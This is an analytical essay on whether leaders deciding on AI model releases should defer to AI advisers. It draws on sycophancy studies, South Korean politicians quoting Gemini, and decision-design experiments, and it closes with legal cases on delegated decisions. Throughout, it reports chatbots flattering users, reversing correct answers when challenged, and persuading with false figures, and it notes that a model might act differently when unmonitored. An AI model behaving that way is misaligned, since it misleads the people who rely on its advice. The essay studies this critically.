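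On average, the adviser made no clear difference. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved by 15% or more, while those who were struggling did about 10% worse. One explanation is that the stronger owners were better at choosing suggestions that suited their business. If so, the advice helped the people who least needed to defer to it. The adviser was an early model, though, and setting prices in a small shop is very different from deciding whether to release an AI system.

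In another experiment, reported in 2025, José Parra-Moyano and colleagues showed more than 300 managers and executives the recent share price of the chip-maker Nvidia and asked them to predict it a month ahead. Some participants then discussed their forecasts with each other, while others consulted ChatGPT, and everyone could revise their forecast. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts were worse than those of the people who had talked to each other.

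All the executives were forecasting the same company's shares, so the study contains far fewer than 300 separate tests. If Nvidia's shares had soared, the optimistic forecasts would have looked accurate. The rise in confidence is more informative because it doesn't depend on what the shares did. Executives felt surer after consulting the AI, although it had not made them more accurate.

### "I asked Gemini"

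In October 2026 South Korea's politicians showed publicly how easily a user can get the verdict he wants. The government had just split up the prosecution service. From 2 October a new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency took over investigations, while a separate Prosecution Service kept the power to bring charges. On 20 October the investigation agency's first chief, Kim Ji-yong, attended a Cabinet meeting chaired by President Lee Jae Myung. The opposition objected that an agency that might have to investigate the president or his ministers should keep its distance from them. No prosecutor general had attended Cabinet in the 25 years from 2000, according to interior ministry records cited in Kang's report for the broadcaster SBS.

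The next day Lee posted a message on X headed "I asked Gemini", with an answer from Google's chatbot that sided entirely with him. The answer cited the Government Organization Act, under which the president directs and supervises the heads of all central government agencies, and a rule that lets those heads attend Cabinet and speak about their work. It also called the opposition's argument unconstitutional and said it was sophistry that would turn the investigators into a sanctuary beyond democratic control. The text of the post reprinted by UDN, a Taiwanese news site, includes the answer but not Lee's question.

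Opposition politicians promptly asked Gemini themselves. Kim Jae-won asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the investigators' neutrality, and the answer was that it could. Yoon Sang-hyun told a parliamentary audit that, according to Gemini, regular attendance was inappropriate. The opposition leader, Jang Dong-hyeok, asked about Lee's own criminal trials, which the courts had suspended when he took office, and said Gemini's answer was that they should of course resume. The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* collects these and several more. One member of parliament obtained an answer that it was improper to use Gemini to justify important affairs of state.

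Na Kyung-won accused the president of getting "a biased answer through a biased question", then published a Gemini answer of her own. According to that answer, the president could face impeachment if he used his supervisory powers to pressure individual investigations. Na presented this as proof that the chiefs' attendance was itself an impeachable offence. OhmyNews pointed out that the answer was conditional and did not find that it was. Lee Jun-seok, from a smaller party, asked why the country didn't replace the president with Gemini. Segye Ilbo reported that Na's colleague Park Soo-young said Gemini was well known to give agreeable answers when users pushed it.

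Lee replied on 22 October that he had turned to Gemini because he wanted people to feel how far his critics had strayed from elementary logic and facts, not because he didn't know the answer, according to OhmyNews. His spokesman, Sung Ki-hong, said the president had only checked facts about the law and had not asked an AI how to govern. Lee also promised not to direct individual investigations. Kim attended Cabinet again on 27 October, The Korea Times reported.

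The spokesman's defence is partly right. Lee had been calling for the chiefs to attend since January, so Gemini did not make the decision, and anyone can look up what the Act says. But the post went well beyond the Act, which allows the president to invite an official but does not show that inviting him is wise, let alone that those who object are sophists.

Human experts treated these questions separately. The law professor Cha Jin-a told Baek, Kim and Hong, reporters for the news agency Newspim, that the rules let the president bring the chiefs into the meeting, but that he should respect the custom of leaving them out because their presence weakens public trust in investigations. Her answer included the points in both sides' chatbot answers. Lee's was about what the law permits, and his opponents' were mostly about how attendance would affect trust. Neither side had found a clear factual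 error in Gemini's answers, and each had received a verdict that suited it.

### Wording and flattery

The Korean politicians wanted material to support their arguments, but a leader who honestly wants advice can also steer the answer without noticing. In the AlgorithmWatch study mentioned earlier, Marsh describes a test in which a chatbot drafted replies to two German politicians' offices about AI regulation. Each office asked what the evidence most strongly supported and stressed that it wanted to be evidence-based. The chatbot wrote to the Social Democrat's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and to the office of Friedrich Merz, the Christian Democrat, that it favoured caution about regulation. It reported "medium" confidence both times.

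Besides the name, the two emails differed in the worry they raised, which was powerful companies in one and red tape in the other. The test therefore can't show whether the chatbot was responding to the party or to the worry. The distinction hardly matters for a leader, because an executive who writes "I'm worried we are rushing this" and one who writes "I'm worried we are losing the market" may receive opposite verdicts on the same test results.

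Some effects are harder to guess. A chatbot rated an argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when Marsh's team attributed it to a university economics institute, and at 0.58 when they attributed the same words to a foundation known for opposing nuclear power. Many people would instead give more credit to an argument that had persuaded an opponent. These were small tests, and similar changes often made no difference.

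Researchers call the tendency to tell users what they want to hear *sycophancy*. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that five AI assistants would often abandon a correct answer when the user merely questioned it. This was partly because training rewards answers that people rate highly, and people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that eleven leading models endorsed users' conduct about 50% more often than people did, and that users trusted the flattering answers more.

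The War College's examiners also saw AI systems back down when challenged. When they told Grok that its answers were becoming too operational, it agreed at once. When they challenged Claude on a planning error, it replied, "Of course. You're right." Boyce and colleagues say all four systems gave way instead of defending a position. This makes asking "Are you sure?", a common way to test an adviser, unreliable. If the answer changes, the executive learns little about the release, because the adviser might have backed down from a good answer as readily as from a bad one.

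### Persuasion

Research on persuasion gives little support to the idea that a leader would notice bad advice because it would be less convincing. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI persuaded people better than debating champions did and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers.

An AI adviser can be persuasive without being accurate. In an earlier set of experiments with nearly 77,000 people, published in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the training and prompts that made AI systems more persuasive about politics also tended to make their claims less accurate. The most persuasive systems persuaded people by using many facts and figures, some of which were false. This does not mean that a persuasive adviser is wrong, and even an accurate adviser must be able to persuade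 people to be useful.

If an executive finds an AI adviser's reasons for "delay six weeks" compelling, she has learned something about how well the adviser argues. She can usefully check some of those reasons against the test reports. But her conviction is weaker evidence that the advice is right than it would be with an ordinarily persuasive human adviser, because the AI could perhaps have made an equally convincing case for "release today".

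### When the advice is about AI

Three things make these problems worse when the decision is about AI itself.

The company that built an AI adviser may gain or lose from its answer. A minister who asks a chatbot whether to restrict chatbots is consulting a product of the industry she would restrict. An AI company's executive may be asking her own company's model about its next launch, or a rival's model about a launch that would hurt the rival. There are also milder commercial pressures. In a World Journal opinion article, a member of Meta's Oversight Board argues that AI companies earn more when users come back, and that users come back to systems that make them feel understood. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had praised a user for deciding to stop taking prescribed medicine. At the War College, Gemini described Chinese activities at length without naming China until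 an examiner pressed it. Boyce and colleagues mention the need to sell models worldwide as one possible reason, alongside ethical guidelines and gaps in the data.

None of this proves that any model slants its advice about AI policy in its maker's favour. An outsider could test for this by asking a model the same question about its maker and about a competitor, changing only the name.

An executive deciding whether to release a new AI model might be taking advice from that model or its predecessor. Any fault that makes the release dangerous could also affect the advice, even if it comes from the predecessor, because companies build new models partly from old ones. For example, if engineers are unsure whether the model behaves the same when there are no signs of monitoring, they cannot rely on the model's own answer.

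Finally, leaders who consult the same model can make the same mistake at once. Suppose five companies must each decide whether a dangerous technique is safe to use, and each has an adviser that is right 70% of the time. If the companies follow their advisers and the advisers err independently, all five will be wrong about once in 400 decisions. If they all follow one shared adviser, all five will be wrong three times in ten. Each company's accuracy is the same in both cases, so none would notice the difference from its own record, but it matters to the public, which may be able to survive one careless release but not five.

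Real models fall between these extremes. The Korean politicians used the same model and got opposite answers because they wanted opposite things. AI executives tend to want similar things, and Marsh warns that when officials all prompt a chatbot in much the same way, their apparent agreement may come from the chatbot.

### Human advisers do this too

A defender of AI advice can argue that all of these complaints also apply to people. Courtiers flattered kings, and consultants recommend projects that create work for consultants. Officials who went to the same universities and read the same newspapers make the same mistakes, and Kent's office was wrong about the Cuban missiles. The War College's examiners noticed that human students also give way under questioning, particularly those who would rather move on than argue with a professor.

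The sample-size problem applies to people as well. No executive has made 350 strategic decisions whose outcomes are known, so none can show that she, or her chief of staff, is right 70% of the time. If the lack of a record is a reason not to defer to the AI, it is equally a reason for an executive not to trust her own instinct on the grounds that it has served her well so far.

This reply is strong, and it rules out comparing a flawed machine with an ideal counsellor. The machine does have one advantage, which is that its flattery is much easier to measure. In an afternoon, researchers can ask an AI system the same question a hundred times, with a different hint of the boss's opinion each time and no memory of the earlier attempts. They can't do this with a chief of staff, who would remember being asked before.

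In other respects, human advisers' biases are easier to correct for. A leader who has worked with a finance director for eight years may know that he overestimates the risk of running out of money, and can discount his warnings. An update can change an AI model's biases overnight, so her experience of the old version may no longer apply. She can also choose human advisers whose interests conflict, as the White House staff secretary did when he sent an idea to people likely to oppose it. Two copies of the same model are poorly suited to challenging each other in this way, although models from different developers might do better.

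### Evidence that would justify deferring

An executive has reason to defer to an AI adviser on a particular kind of question if it has a record of accuracy on that kind, and not merely a general reputation for intelligence. For example, she might ask whether a team will finish its safeguards by the date it promised. A large company sets hundreds of such dates, so it could record forecasts for each from the adviser, the team's manager and whoever advises the executive now, and see after a year or two whose were closest. If the adviser was clearly the most accurate, she would be foolish to prefer her own hunch.

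The adviser has to give its answers before anyone knows the outcome. Tests on past events are quicker, but the material the AI has read often contains the answers. For this reason, *AI forecasting in 2026* does not accept several papers' claims that AI has beaten superforecasters. The company should also repeat some of the questions with different wording and with hints that the executive prefers one answer or the other, since good average accuracy is little reassurance if the answers depend on what she wants to hear. It would have to repeat these checks after a major update to the AI. For questions about AI, someone other than the developer should score the answers.

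A record of forecasts would still not show that following the adviser's verdicts leads to better results. To test that, an organisation needs to experiment with decisions it makes often, such as which of several thousand factories to inspect or which customers to offer a discount. It could follow the adviser in a random half of the cases, leave the other half to its managers and compare the results, as Otis and colleagues did with the Kenyan businesses. An agency that found more violations per visit with the adviser's list would have good reason to use it.

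The executive has no such record for the verdict "delay six weeks", and her company will not release enough models to build one. Some of the claims behind the verdict may have a record, such as the forecast that her engineers will find another serious flaw before the new date. Even if she trusts that forecast, she still has to decide whether finding the flaw is worth a six-week delay.

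## Ways of presenting a verdict that leave room for judgment

An adviser can present the verdict "delay six weeks" in several ways, some of which make the executive more likely to weigh the choice herself. The table compares five arrangements and adds a sixth, the *conditional verdict*, which includes the value weights behind the advice and the fact that would reverse it. The times in the table are rough guesses for the release case.

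| Arrangement | What the executive does | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | Reads "delay six weeks" and accepts or rejects it | Seconds |
| Verdict with reasons | Reads the verdict and the adviser's case for it | A few minutes |
| View first | Reads the test results, writes down what she would do, then sees the verdict | Most of her twenty minutes |
| Evidence without a verdict | Reads the case for and against each option, then decides | All twenty minutes |
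| Tie-break | Decides without seeing the verdict; if the AI disagrees, a colleague who has seen neither answer chooses | Most of her twenty minutes, and as much again of the colleague's if there is a tie to break |
| Conditional verdict | Reads the verdict, its weights and the fact that would reverse it | About a minute, or longer if she checks the fact |

### Adding reasons

Adding reasons is the easiest way to improve a bare verdict. The executive can check some of them against the test reports, and she may notice that one is out of date.

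But reasons can also make a wrong verdict harder to reject. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier experiments in which people accepted an AI's recommendation more often when it came with an explanation, whether or not the AI was correct. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes several studies in which most participants didn't engage with the explanations. Those who did tended to become overconfident, even when the explanation contained no useful information.

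Miller also objects that the reasons usually cover only one option. An executive given six good reasons for a delay learns little about releasing the model to a few dozen vetted customers, which may be the better choice. If she finds the reasons unconvincing, she has no other analysis to draw on.

### Deciding before seeing the verdict

Some researchers have tried to make people think by delaying the recommendation, which psychologists call *cognitive forcing*. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation only if they asked for it, some had to give their own answer first and could then change it, and some had to wait 30 seconds to see it.

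According to Miller, forcing designs slightly reduced people's acceptance of wrong recommendations, compared with explaining the recommendations, but didn't measurably improve people's overall performance. People also liked the forcing designs least. Buçinca and colleagues attribute this to a general reluctance to make mental effort.

Writing down her own view before reading the adviser's verdict makes it harder for an executive to count the same evidence twice. If she has written "release today, because the safeguards we have would stop most attackers", she can also see exactly where the adviser disagrees.

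The risk is that she will then defend what she wrote. Le and colleagues describe studies in which experts reading X-rays relied less on an AI's advice when they had answered first, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. In a different study, people predicted whether offenders would be arrested again, and they were about equally accurate whether they answered before or after seeing the AI's advice.

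### Evidence for and against each option

Miller wanted more than a delay. He asked readers to imagine two friends with equally good judgment. Bluster always says what you should do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest, but never tells you what to do. Miller thought AI advisers were built like Bluster and should often be more like Prudence. He called Prudence's approach *evaluative AI*.

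In the release case, the executive might propose releasing today. The adviser would give her the strongest facts for and against it, such as the borderline test result and the competitor's launch next week. She could then propose a two-week delay, and the adviser would do the same for that option. The adviser could rule out hopeless options at the start, but she would choose which of the rest to explore.

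Miller recommends evaluative AI for decisions that are fairly rare, have medium or high stakes, leave a human accountable and allow time to explore. The release decision meets the first three conditions but may not allow time to explore. Miller accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made in large numbers. He also says evaluative AI doesn't help people determine how much each outcome matters, so the executive would still have to decide that herself.

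In a 2003 study he cites, Jenny Rudolph observed trainee anaesthetists working out what was wrong with a patient. Those who fixed on one explanation did badly, but those who kept an open mind about all of them did not do much better. The best quickly formed a view and then looked for evidence against it. This suggests that an executive who has written down "release today" should first ask for the best evidence that she is wrong.

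#### House prices

Le and colleagues tested evaluative AI on 302 members of the public, who judged whether the price of each of twelve houses was low, medium or high. The AI measured how strongly each feature of a house counted for or against each price:

weight of evidence = log [ P(feature | this price) / P(feature | another price) ]

Suppose 60% of low-priced houses are old, but only 20% of other houses are. Old age is three times as common among low-priced houses as among the others, so the logarithm of that ratio is positive and age counts in favour of "low". A feature equally common in both groups has a weight of zero.

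One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence for it. Another saw only that evidence. Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina had tried this approach in 2022, hoping people would think harder and learn more. The remaining group saw the evidence for and against all three prices, with no recommendation.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed with the AI when it was right | Brier score (lower is better) |
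|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and the evidence for it | 74% | 18% | 0.29 |
| The same evidence, recommendation hidden | 54% | 41% | 0.30 |
| Evidence for and against all three prices | 53% | 24% | 0.27 |

People made the best forecasts when they saw the full evidence, and they took no longer than the other two groups, about 18 minutes. Hiding the recommendation and showing only the evidence for it worked badly. Le and colleagues think this was because people couldn't tell which conclusion the evidence supported, and that the link was more obvious in Gajos and Mamykina's task.

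Le and colleagues chose the houses in this experiment so that the AI was wrong about half of them, which makes hiding its verdict look very useful. If people behaved the same way with an adviser that was right in 85 of 100 cases, showing them the full evidence without a recommendation would prevent about 3 wrong agreements but also about 6 right ones. At these rates, withholding the recommendation reduces errors of this kind only if the adviser is right less than about 76% of the time, though people might treat a better adviser differently.

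Evidence can also mislead people when it comes without a verdict. For one house, every feature shown supported a medium price. All the participants chose medium, but the price was high.

#### Word puzzles

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, studied the kind of mistakes people make as well as the number. They gave 290 people puzzles of sixteen words, some chosen to mislead, and asked whether a particular theme was present. One group worked alone. Three groups received an AI's yes or no, either by itself, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The last group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

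The groups did not differ measurably in accuracy. To compare their errors, Benk and Miller used two measures from signal detection theory. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can tell real themes from false ones. The *criterion* is how much evidence she needs before she says yes. If *H* is the share of real themes that she accepts and *F* the share of false ones, then:

sensitivity = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

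criterion = −½ [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

Z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Suppose Ann accepts 50% of real themes and 16% of false ones, while Ben accepts 84% and 50%. Both have a sensitivity of 1, and if half the themes are real, both are right 67% of the time. But Ann's criterion is 0.5 and Ben's is −0.5, which means she misses more real themes and he accepts more false ones.

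If Ann and Ben were judging whether AI models are dangerous, Ann would release half of the dangerous ones and Ben would hold back half of the harmless ones. They would be equally accurate, but a leader who considers an attack 50 times as bad as a delay would much prefer Ben.

In the experiment, people working alone had a criterion of about 1.16, which is cautious. A recommendation lowered it by 0.19, a recommendation with exploration tools by 0.21, and a recommendation with an explanation by 0.34. Help without a recommendation lowered it by only 0.09, which could be chance. People who knew more about such puzzles had better sensitivity, but their criterion was no different.

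Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, but it's less clear that it did any harm. Even the group with explanations stayed well above the neutral point of zero, so recommendations made cautious people less cautious without making them credulous. The effect on the executive would also depend on the question. She would delay more often if she needed less evidence to agree that a model is dangerous, and release more often if she needed less to agree that it is safe.

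People who had only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds per puzzle on average. Those who explored the evidence without one took 48.5 seconds, about two thirds longer, and were equally accurate. Le and colleagues found no such difference in time, so it probably depends on how much work it takes to explore the evidence.

All of this evidence comes from members of the public solving word puzzles with an AI that was right 70% of the time. An executive who knows her company and has much to lose may maintain her standards better than they did, or she may lower them further because she has only twenty minutes. Miller also helped run both experiments on his own proposal, so independent tests would be useful.

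#### How much evidence to give her

The evidence needn't fill four pages. In *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026), people chose between two options by uncovering facts one at a time and making notes. A chatbot then summarised the notes without recommending either option. In two experiments with 54 people each, those who had summaries chose more accurately and felt more confident than those without, especially when useful facts turned up unpredictably. Short summaries of the main point helped people combine the facts efficiently, while detailed ones led them to search further. The executive could start with a short summary and ask for details about whatever surprises her.

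The adviser's choice of facts matters. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) gave 13 non-experts an assistant for classifying suspicious network traffic. It presented evidence for and against each type of attack without recommending one. Accuracy rose by 21.1% and the work took 24% less time. But the assistant also picked out the information worth looking at, which may account for some of the gain.

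Experts need a different selection. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, note that doctors often complain about systems that alert them to things they already know. They watched 25 physicians use eight kinds of AI information to decide how to treat complex cases of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The physicians valued information that fitted the part of the decision they were working on and added to what they knew. The executive already knows that competitors exist, but she may not know that the engineers were unable to repeat one of the tests.

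### A second person to break ties

In all these arrangements the executive has to decide what to do when she and the AI disagree. The evidence on overrides suggests that people do this badly. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose giving that decision to someone else. A person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides the case independently.

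The tie-break was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten datasets tested, which together held more than 41,000 human decisions on matters such as skin cancer, faked videos, false headlines and rearrest. The overall gain was 4.45 percentage points, and gains in individual datasets ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 points.

The reason is that people mostly stuck with their own answer when the AI disagreed with them. They adopted its answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. A second person, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right.

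Let *h* be the chance that a person is right and *a* the chance that the AI is. Let *u* be the share of correct contrary advice that people take up, and *r* the share of incorrect contrary advice that they reject. The two arrangements are then right this often:

advice: *ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*r* + (1 − *h*)*au*

tie-break: *ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*ah*

The first term covers the cases where both are right, and the others cover the two kinds of disagreement. The formulas differ only in who settles a disagreement. With advice, the result depends on *r* and *u*, the person's skill at judging the AI, while with a tie-break it depends on *h*, the second person's skill at the task.

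Suppose each person is right 70% of the time and the AI 85%. In 100 decisions, both are right in 59.5, only the person is right in 10.5, and only the AI is right in 25.5. People who receive advice stay right in 80% of the 10.5 and switch to the AI's correct answer in 34% of the 25.5, which gives about 77 right decisions in total. The second person gets 70% of the decisions in both groups right, which raises the total to about 85. Adopting every AI verdict without any human judgment also gives 85.

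The next table keeps people at 70% and changes the AI.

| AI is right | Advice | Tie-break | Adopting every verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 73% | 78% | 70% |
| 85% | 77% | 85% | 85% |
| 95% | 79% | 89% | 95% |

A tie-break helps most when people and the AI are about equally good. Once the AI is clearly better, simply accepting its verdict works better. In one of the ten datasets, on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, and a second guesser who is barely better than chance does little to settle a disagreement. A leader can also beat the tie-break without accepting every verdict. If the AI is right 85% of the time, a leader who accepts 90% of its correct contrary advice and rejects only a quarter of the incorrect advice would do slightly better than the tie-break.

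The formulas assume that everyone's mistakes are independent, but cases that fool a machine often fool people too, so the second person rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time. If the second person in the example settles 71% of disagreements correctly when the AI is right and 47% when it is wrong, instead of 70% of both, the tie-break's accuracy falls from 84.7% to about 82.5%. That is still more accurate than advice, but less accurate than the AI alone.

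*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, reports the same pattern in six datasets. The tie-break beat a majority vote of three people in all six but never beat the AI alone. Two of the datasets contained forecasts of geopolitical events, the closest thing in either paper to a strategic decision.

#### The tie-break in the release case

An obvious drawback is the need for extra judges. Between 20% and 49% of cases needed a second person across the ten datasets, and 36% would in the worked example. The executive might have to ask a board member to spend twenty minutes on the test reports without hearing anyone else's opinion. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving the most experienced people for this role, since they are expensive and would see only the disputed cases.

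Berger and colleagues calculated their results by combining answers that people had already given on their own, so nobody in the datasets was asked to break a tie. A board member who knew her answer would settle a disagreement between the chief executive and the AI might think harder, or might try to guess which side the chief executive was on.

The procedure has a more serious problem when the disagreement is about values. At a 3% chance of an attack, an executive with a weight of 20 says "release", while an AI and a board member with a weight of 50 say "delay". The procedure treats the executive as outvoted, although nobody has made a mistake. It would be better to ask all three for their forecasts, have the board member settle any dispute about the forecasts, and leave the weights to whoever has the authority to set them.

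When the AI is wrong, the tie-break also does about 12 points worse than ordinary advice. The mistake that matters most may be wrongly saying "release". An organisation can reduce this danger by making the AI say "delay" whenever it puts the chance of an attack above a low threshold, such as 2%. If the AI always said "delay", the model would be released only if both people independently wanted that, but the AI would contribute nothing.

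Berger and colleagues stress that a person always approves the final decision, but that person may not be the one in charge. If the executive binds herself to the board member's answer, she gives up her authority to commit whenever she and the AI disagree. If she doesn't, the board member is just another adviser, whose answer she may reject as readily as she would have rejected the AI's.

### A verdict with its conditions attached

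A conditional verdict takes much less time than any of these. In the release case it might read:

"I recommend delaying six weeks. I put the chance of a serious attack at 3% if you release today, and I count an attack as 50 times as bad as the delay. If you count it as less than 33 times as bad, releasing today is the better choice. I also assume the safeguards will remove nearly all the risk. If they would remove less than two thirds of it, releasing today is again the better choice."

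The 33 comes from the earlier example. The two thirds is the loss from a delay, 1, divided by the average loss from a release today, 1.5.

With this verdict, a leader whose own figure is 20 can see that the advice doesn't apply to her. An executive who has just heard that half the safeguards team is leaving can see which sentence the news affects, and that the advice changes if the remaining engineers could only halve the risk. A bare "delay six weeks" would have helped neither of them. The executive can also see that, if she has ten minutes left, she should find out whether the head of the safeguards team believes the risk can be cut by two thirds.

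Neither Benk and Miller nor Le and colleagues tested advice in this form, and Berger and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison, so for now we can only infer its benefits. The closest arrangement in those experiments gives reason for caution, because Benk and Miller's participants who got a recommendation together with tools for exploring alternatives lowered their standard of evidence about as much as those who got only the recommendation. The executive may likewise read only the first three words.

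The adviser also chooses which fact to mention as one that would reverse its verdict. If it names the safeguards, she may check those carefully and never ask whether the 3% came from a test the engineers couldn't repeat. A precise figure such as 33 can also make a rough forecast look better than it is. An adviser that can say only "between 2% and 6%" should give the matching range, 17 to 50.

Researchers could easily test whether managers given conditional verdicts notice the fact that would reverse the verdict more often than managers given bare ones. That fact should be true in half the cases and appear somewhere in the background papers. The test should also include cases where the adviser names the wrong fact.

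### If she asks another chatbot

Executives can easily get around any arrangement that withholds or delays the verdict. They can paste the evidence into another chatbot, ask "So what should I do?" and have a verdict in ten seconds. South Korea's politicians got the verdicts they wanted within a day.

Miller's experience is mildly encouraging. When he asked more than a hundred people at a talk which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. But they weren't facing a deadline, such as a launch that afternoon, and Buçinca's participants disliked being made to think when they had to do it. Some executives will probably look for a shortcut.

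Asking a second chatbot would usually give the executive worse advice than the verdict she was denied. The second chatbot doesn't have the full test reports, unless she sends confidential material outside the company. It also doesn't have her value weights, and her wording may reveal which answer she hopes for. If it has only the four pages, its agreement adds no new evidence.

A complete ban on verdicts is probably a mistake. The company's own adviser could give a leader a verdict, in the conditional form, whenever she asks, provided she first writes down what she would do and why. She would wait two or three minutes for it instead of going elsewhere. For routine matters on which the adviser has a good record, she could have the verdict immediately, since the delay would waste time and, on Berger and colleagues' figures, her second thoughts would often reduce accuracy.

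She could still type "release" without thinking, just to unlock the answer. Software can't prevent that, but a chief of staff who reads the entry and asks her what she meant has a better chance.

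## When adopting a verdict still counts as deciding

An executive who types "release" only to unlock the adviser's verdict, and then approves whatever appears, has used her decision-making authority but may not have made a decision. Her approval may be a *formality sign-off*, a human approval that in practice never changes the outcome.

Judges have argued for almost a century about what a person must do for a decision to be her own, mostly in cases about officials who signed what their staff had prepared.

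### The Secretary and the 10,000 pages

In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, signed an order capping what agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for buying and selling livestock. The law allowed this only after a "full hearing". The agents sued, alleging that Wallace had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew about the case only from talking to his staff.

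In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), livestock market agents alleged that Agriculture Secretary Henry Wallace had issued an order setting their maximum rates without hearing or reading the evidence. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes held for the US Supreme Court that the agents were entitled to prove this and, if they did, to have the order set aside. "The one who decides must hear," he wrote. An examiner could take the evidence in Wallace's place, staff could sift and analyse it, and the lawyers could argue in writing, but the officer who made the findings had to "consider and appraise" the evidence himself.

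An Assistant Secretary had listened to the lawyers' oral argument. If he had also made the decision, Hughes explained, the only question would have been whether Wallace could delegate it. Instead, Wallace took sole responsibility for the order without having heard the argument. An AI verdict can split a decision in the same way. The executive will have to answer for the release, possibly without having read anything, and the adviser that read the test reports cannot share that responsibility.

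The dispute returned to the US Supreme Court two years later, after Wallace had testified. According to the Court's 1938 decision in *Morgan v. United States*, the record held about 10,000 pages of testimony and over 1,000 pages of statistics. Wallace had "dipped into it" to get the general idea. He took the agents' written arguments home and read them, met his officials several times, and accepted their 180 findings but changed some of the rates. When a lawyer asked whether the order was his own conclusion, he said it represented his "own independent reactions to the findings" of his staff.

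Hughes assumed that Wallace had understood the evidence well enough, and he declined to look any further into Wallace's thinking. He struck down the order because the officials who had argued the government's side also wrote the findings, and the agents never had a chance to answer those findings. So a leader can rely heavily on a summary and still have considered the matter. It probably helped that Wallace had taken home and read the case against his own staff.

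By 1941 the dispute had reached the Supreme Court for the fourth time. A lower court had let the agents' lawyers question the Secretary at length about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), Justice Felix Frankfurter held that the Secretary "should never have been subjected to this examination", any more than a judge should be. Officials must consider the evidence, but outsiders normally can't question them to find out whether they did.

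The Court loosened this rule in 1971, in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe*, a case about a motorway through a park in Memphis. It held that lawyers may question an official if they make a strong showing of bad faith, or if the official left no written findings and a court has no other way to review the decision. This gives American officials a good reason to write down their grounds when they decide. But written grounds prove less than they did in 1941, because an AI adviser can produce 180 findings in a minute for a leader who has read none of them.

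### Deciding in someone else's name

In the British case *Carltona* (1943), a company objected that a civil servant, not the minister, had decided to requisition its factory for the war. Lord Greene ruled that a responsible official's decision counted in law as the minister's own, because ministers' functions were so "multifarious" that no minister could attend to all of them personally.

There are exceptions, as the UK Supreme Court's *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020) shows. In 1973 the government detained Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, without trial on an order that a junior minister had signed. Adams twice tried to escape and was convicted both times. The Supreme Court quashed the convictions 45 years later because the law required the Secretary of State to consider the case himself, and he had not. Lord Kerr relied mainly on the wording of the law, but he also held that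 judges should take account of how serious the consequences are. The work would not have been too much for one person, since Merlyn Rees, who became Secretary of State in 1974, considered every such order himself. In an earlier case judges had let junior ministers set the minimum terms of life prisoners, partly because the department had so many to consider (274 in 1990 alone).

An AI adviser can hardly be treated as one of Lord Greene's responsible officials. The judges who trusted junior ministers with decisions about life prisoners noted that those ministers were also answerable to Parliament, whereas a committee of MPs can't summon a chatbot to account for its advice. But any leader can sensibly sort decisions in the same way, handing over those that arrive by the hundred and keeping the few with grave consequences, such as the release.

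A minister may sign a decision himself and still have let someone else make it. In *Lavender* (1970), a company wanted to dig sand and gravel from high-quality farmland. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was to release such land only if the agriculture minister did not object, and the agriculture minister did object. The High Court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had let the objection settle the matter, though he was entitled to have a policy and to give his colleague's opinion great weight. Cirell and Bennett state the principle broadly in *The CPAs Achilles heel*, writing that a public body that must exercise its own judgment cannot ordinarily "adopt a policy of doing what another body wanted".

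In 2005 the Court of Appeal allowed something very close to a standing policy of following an adviser. The Audit Commission rated English councils, and Ealing in London had enough points for "good". The commission rated it "weak", two grades lower, because it gave no better rating to any council whose social services had received zero stars from a separate inspectorate. A High Court judge ruled that the commission had failed to "apply its own mind" and that the downgrade was "an automatic consequence of someone else's decision", Community Care reported. The Court of Appeal disagreed. According to Taylor, Lord Justice Keene said the commission had lawfully decided to "adopt certain principles" of its own.

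The distinction between forecasts and value weights helps reconcile the two cases. The Audit Commission had decided for itself how much failing social services should count against a council, and it took only the measurement from a specialist. The housing minister was supposed to weigh gravel against farmland, but he let the agriculture minister do the weighing. On this reading, an executive who adopts the rule "if the outside testers find that a model has passed the threshold, we will not release it" has made a decision, and she merely applies it to each later result. If her rule is "we will do whatever the adviser recommends", she has handed over the value weights as well.

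### A letter that nobody decided to send

In December 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a letter that appeared to say that about A$839,000 would clear his debt, including interest. He paid it. The office later told him the letter was a mistake and he still owed interest. An official had typed some details into a template, and a computer had produced the letter.

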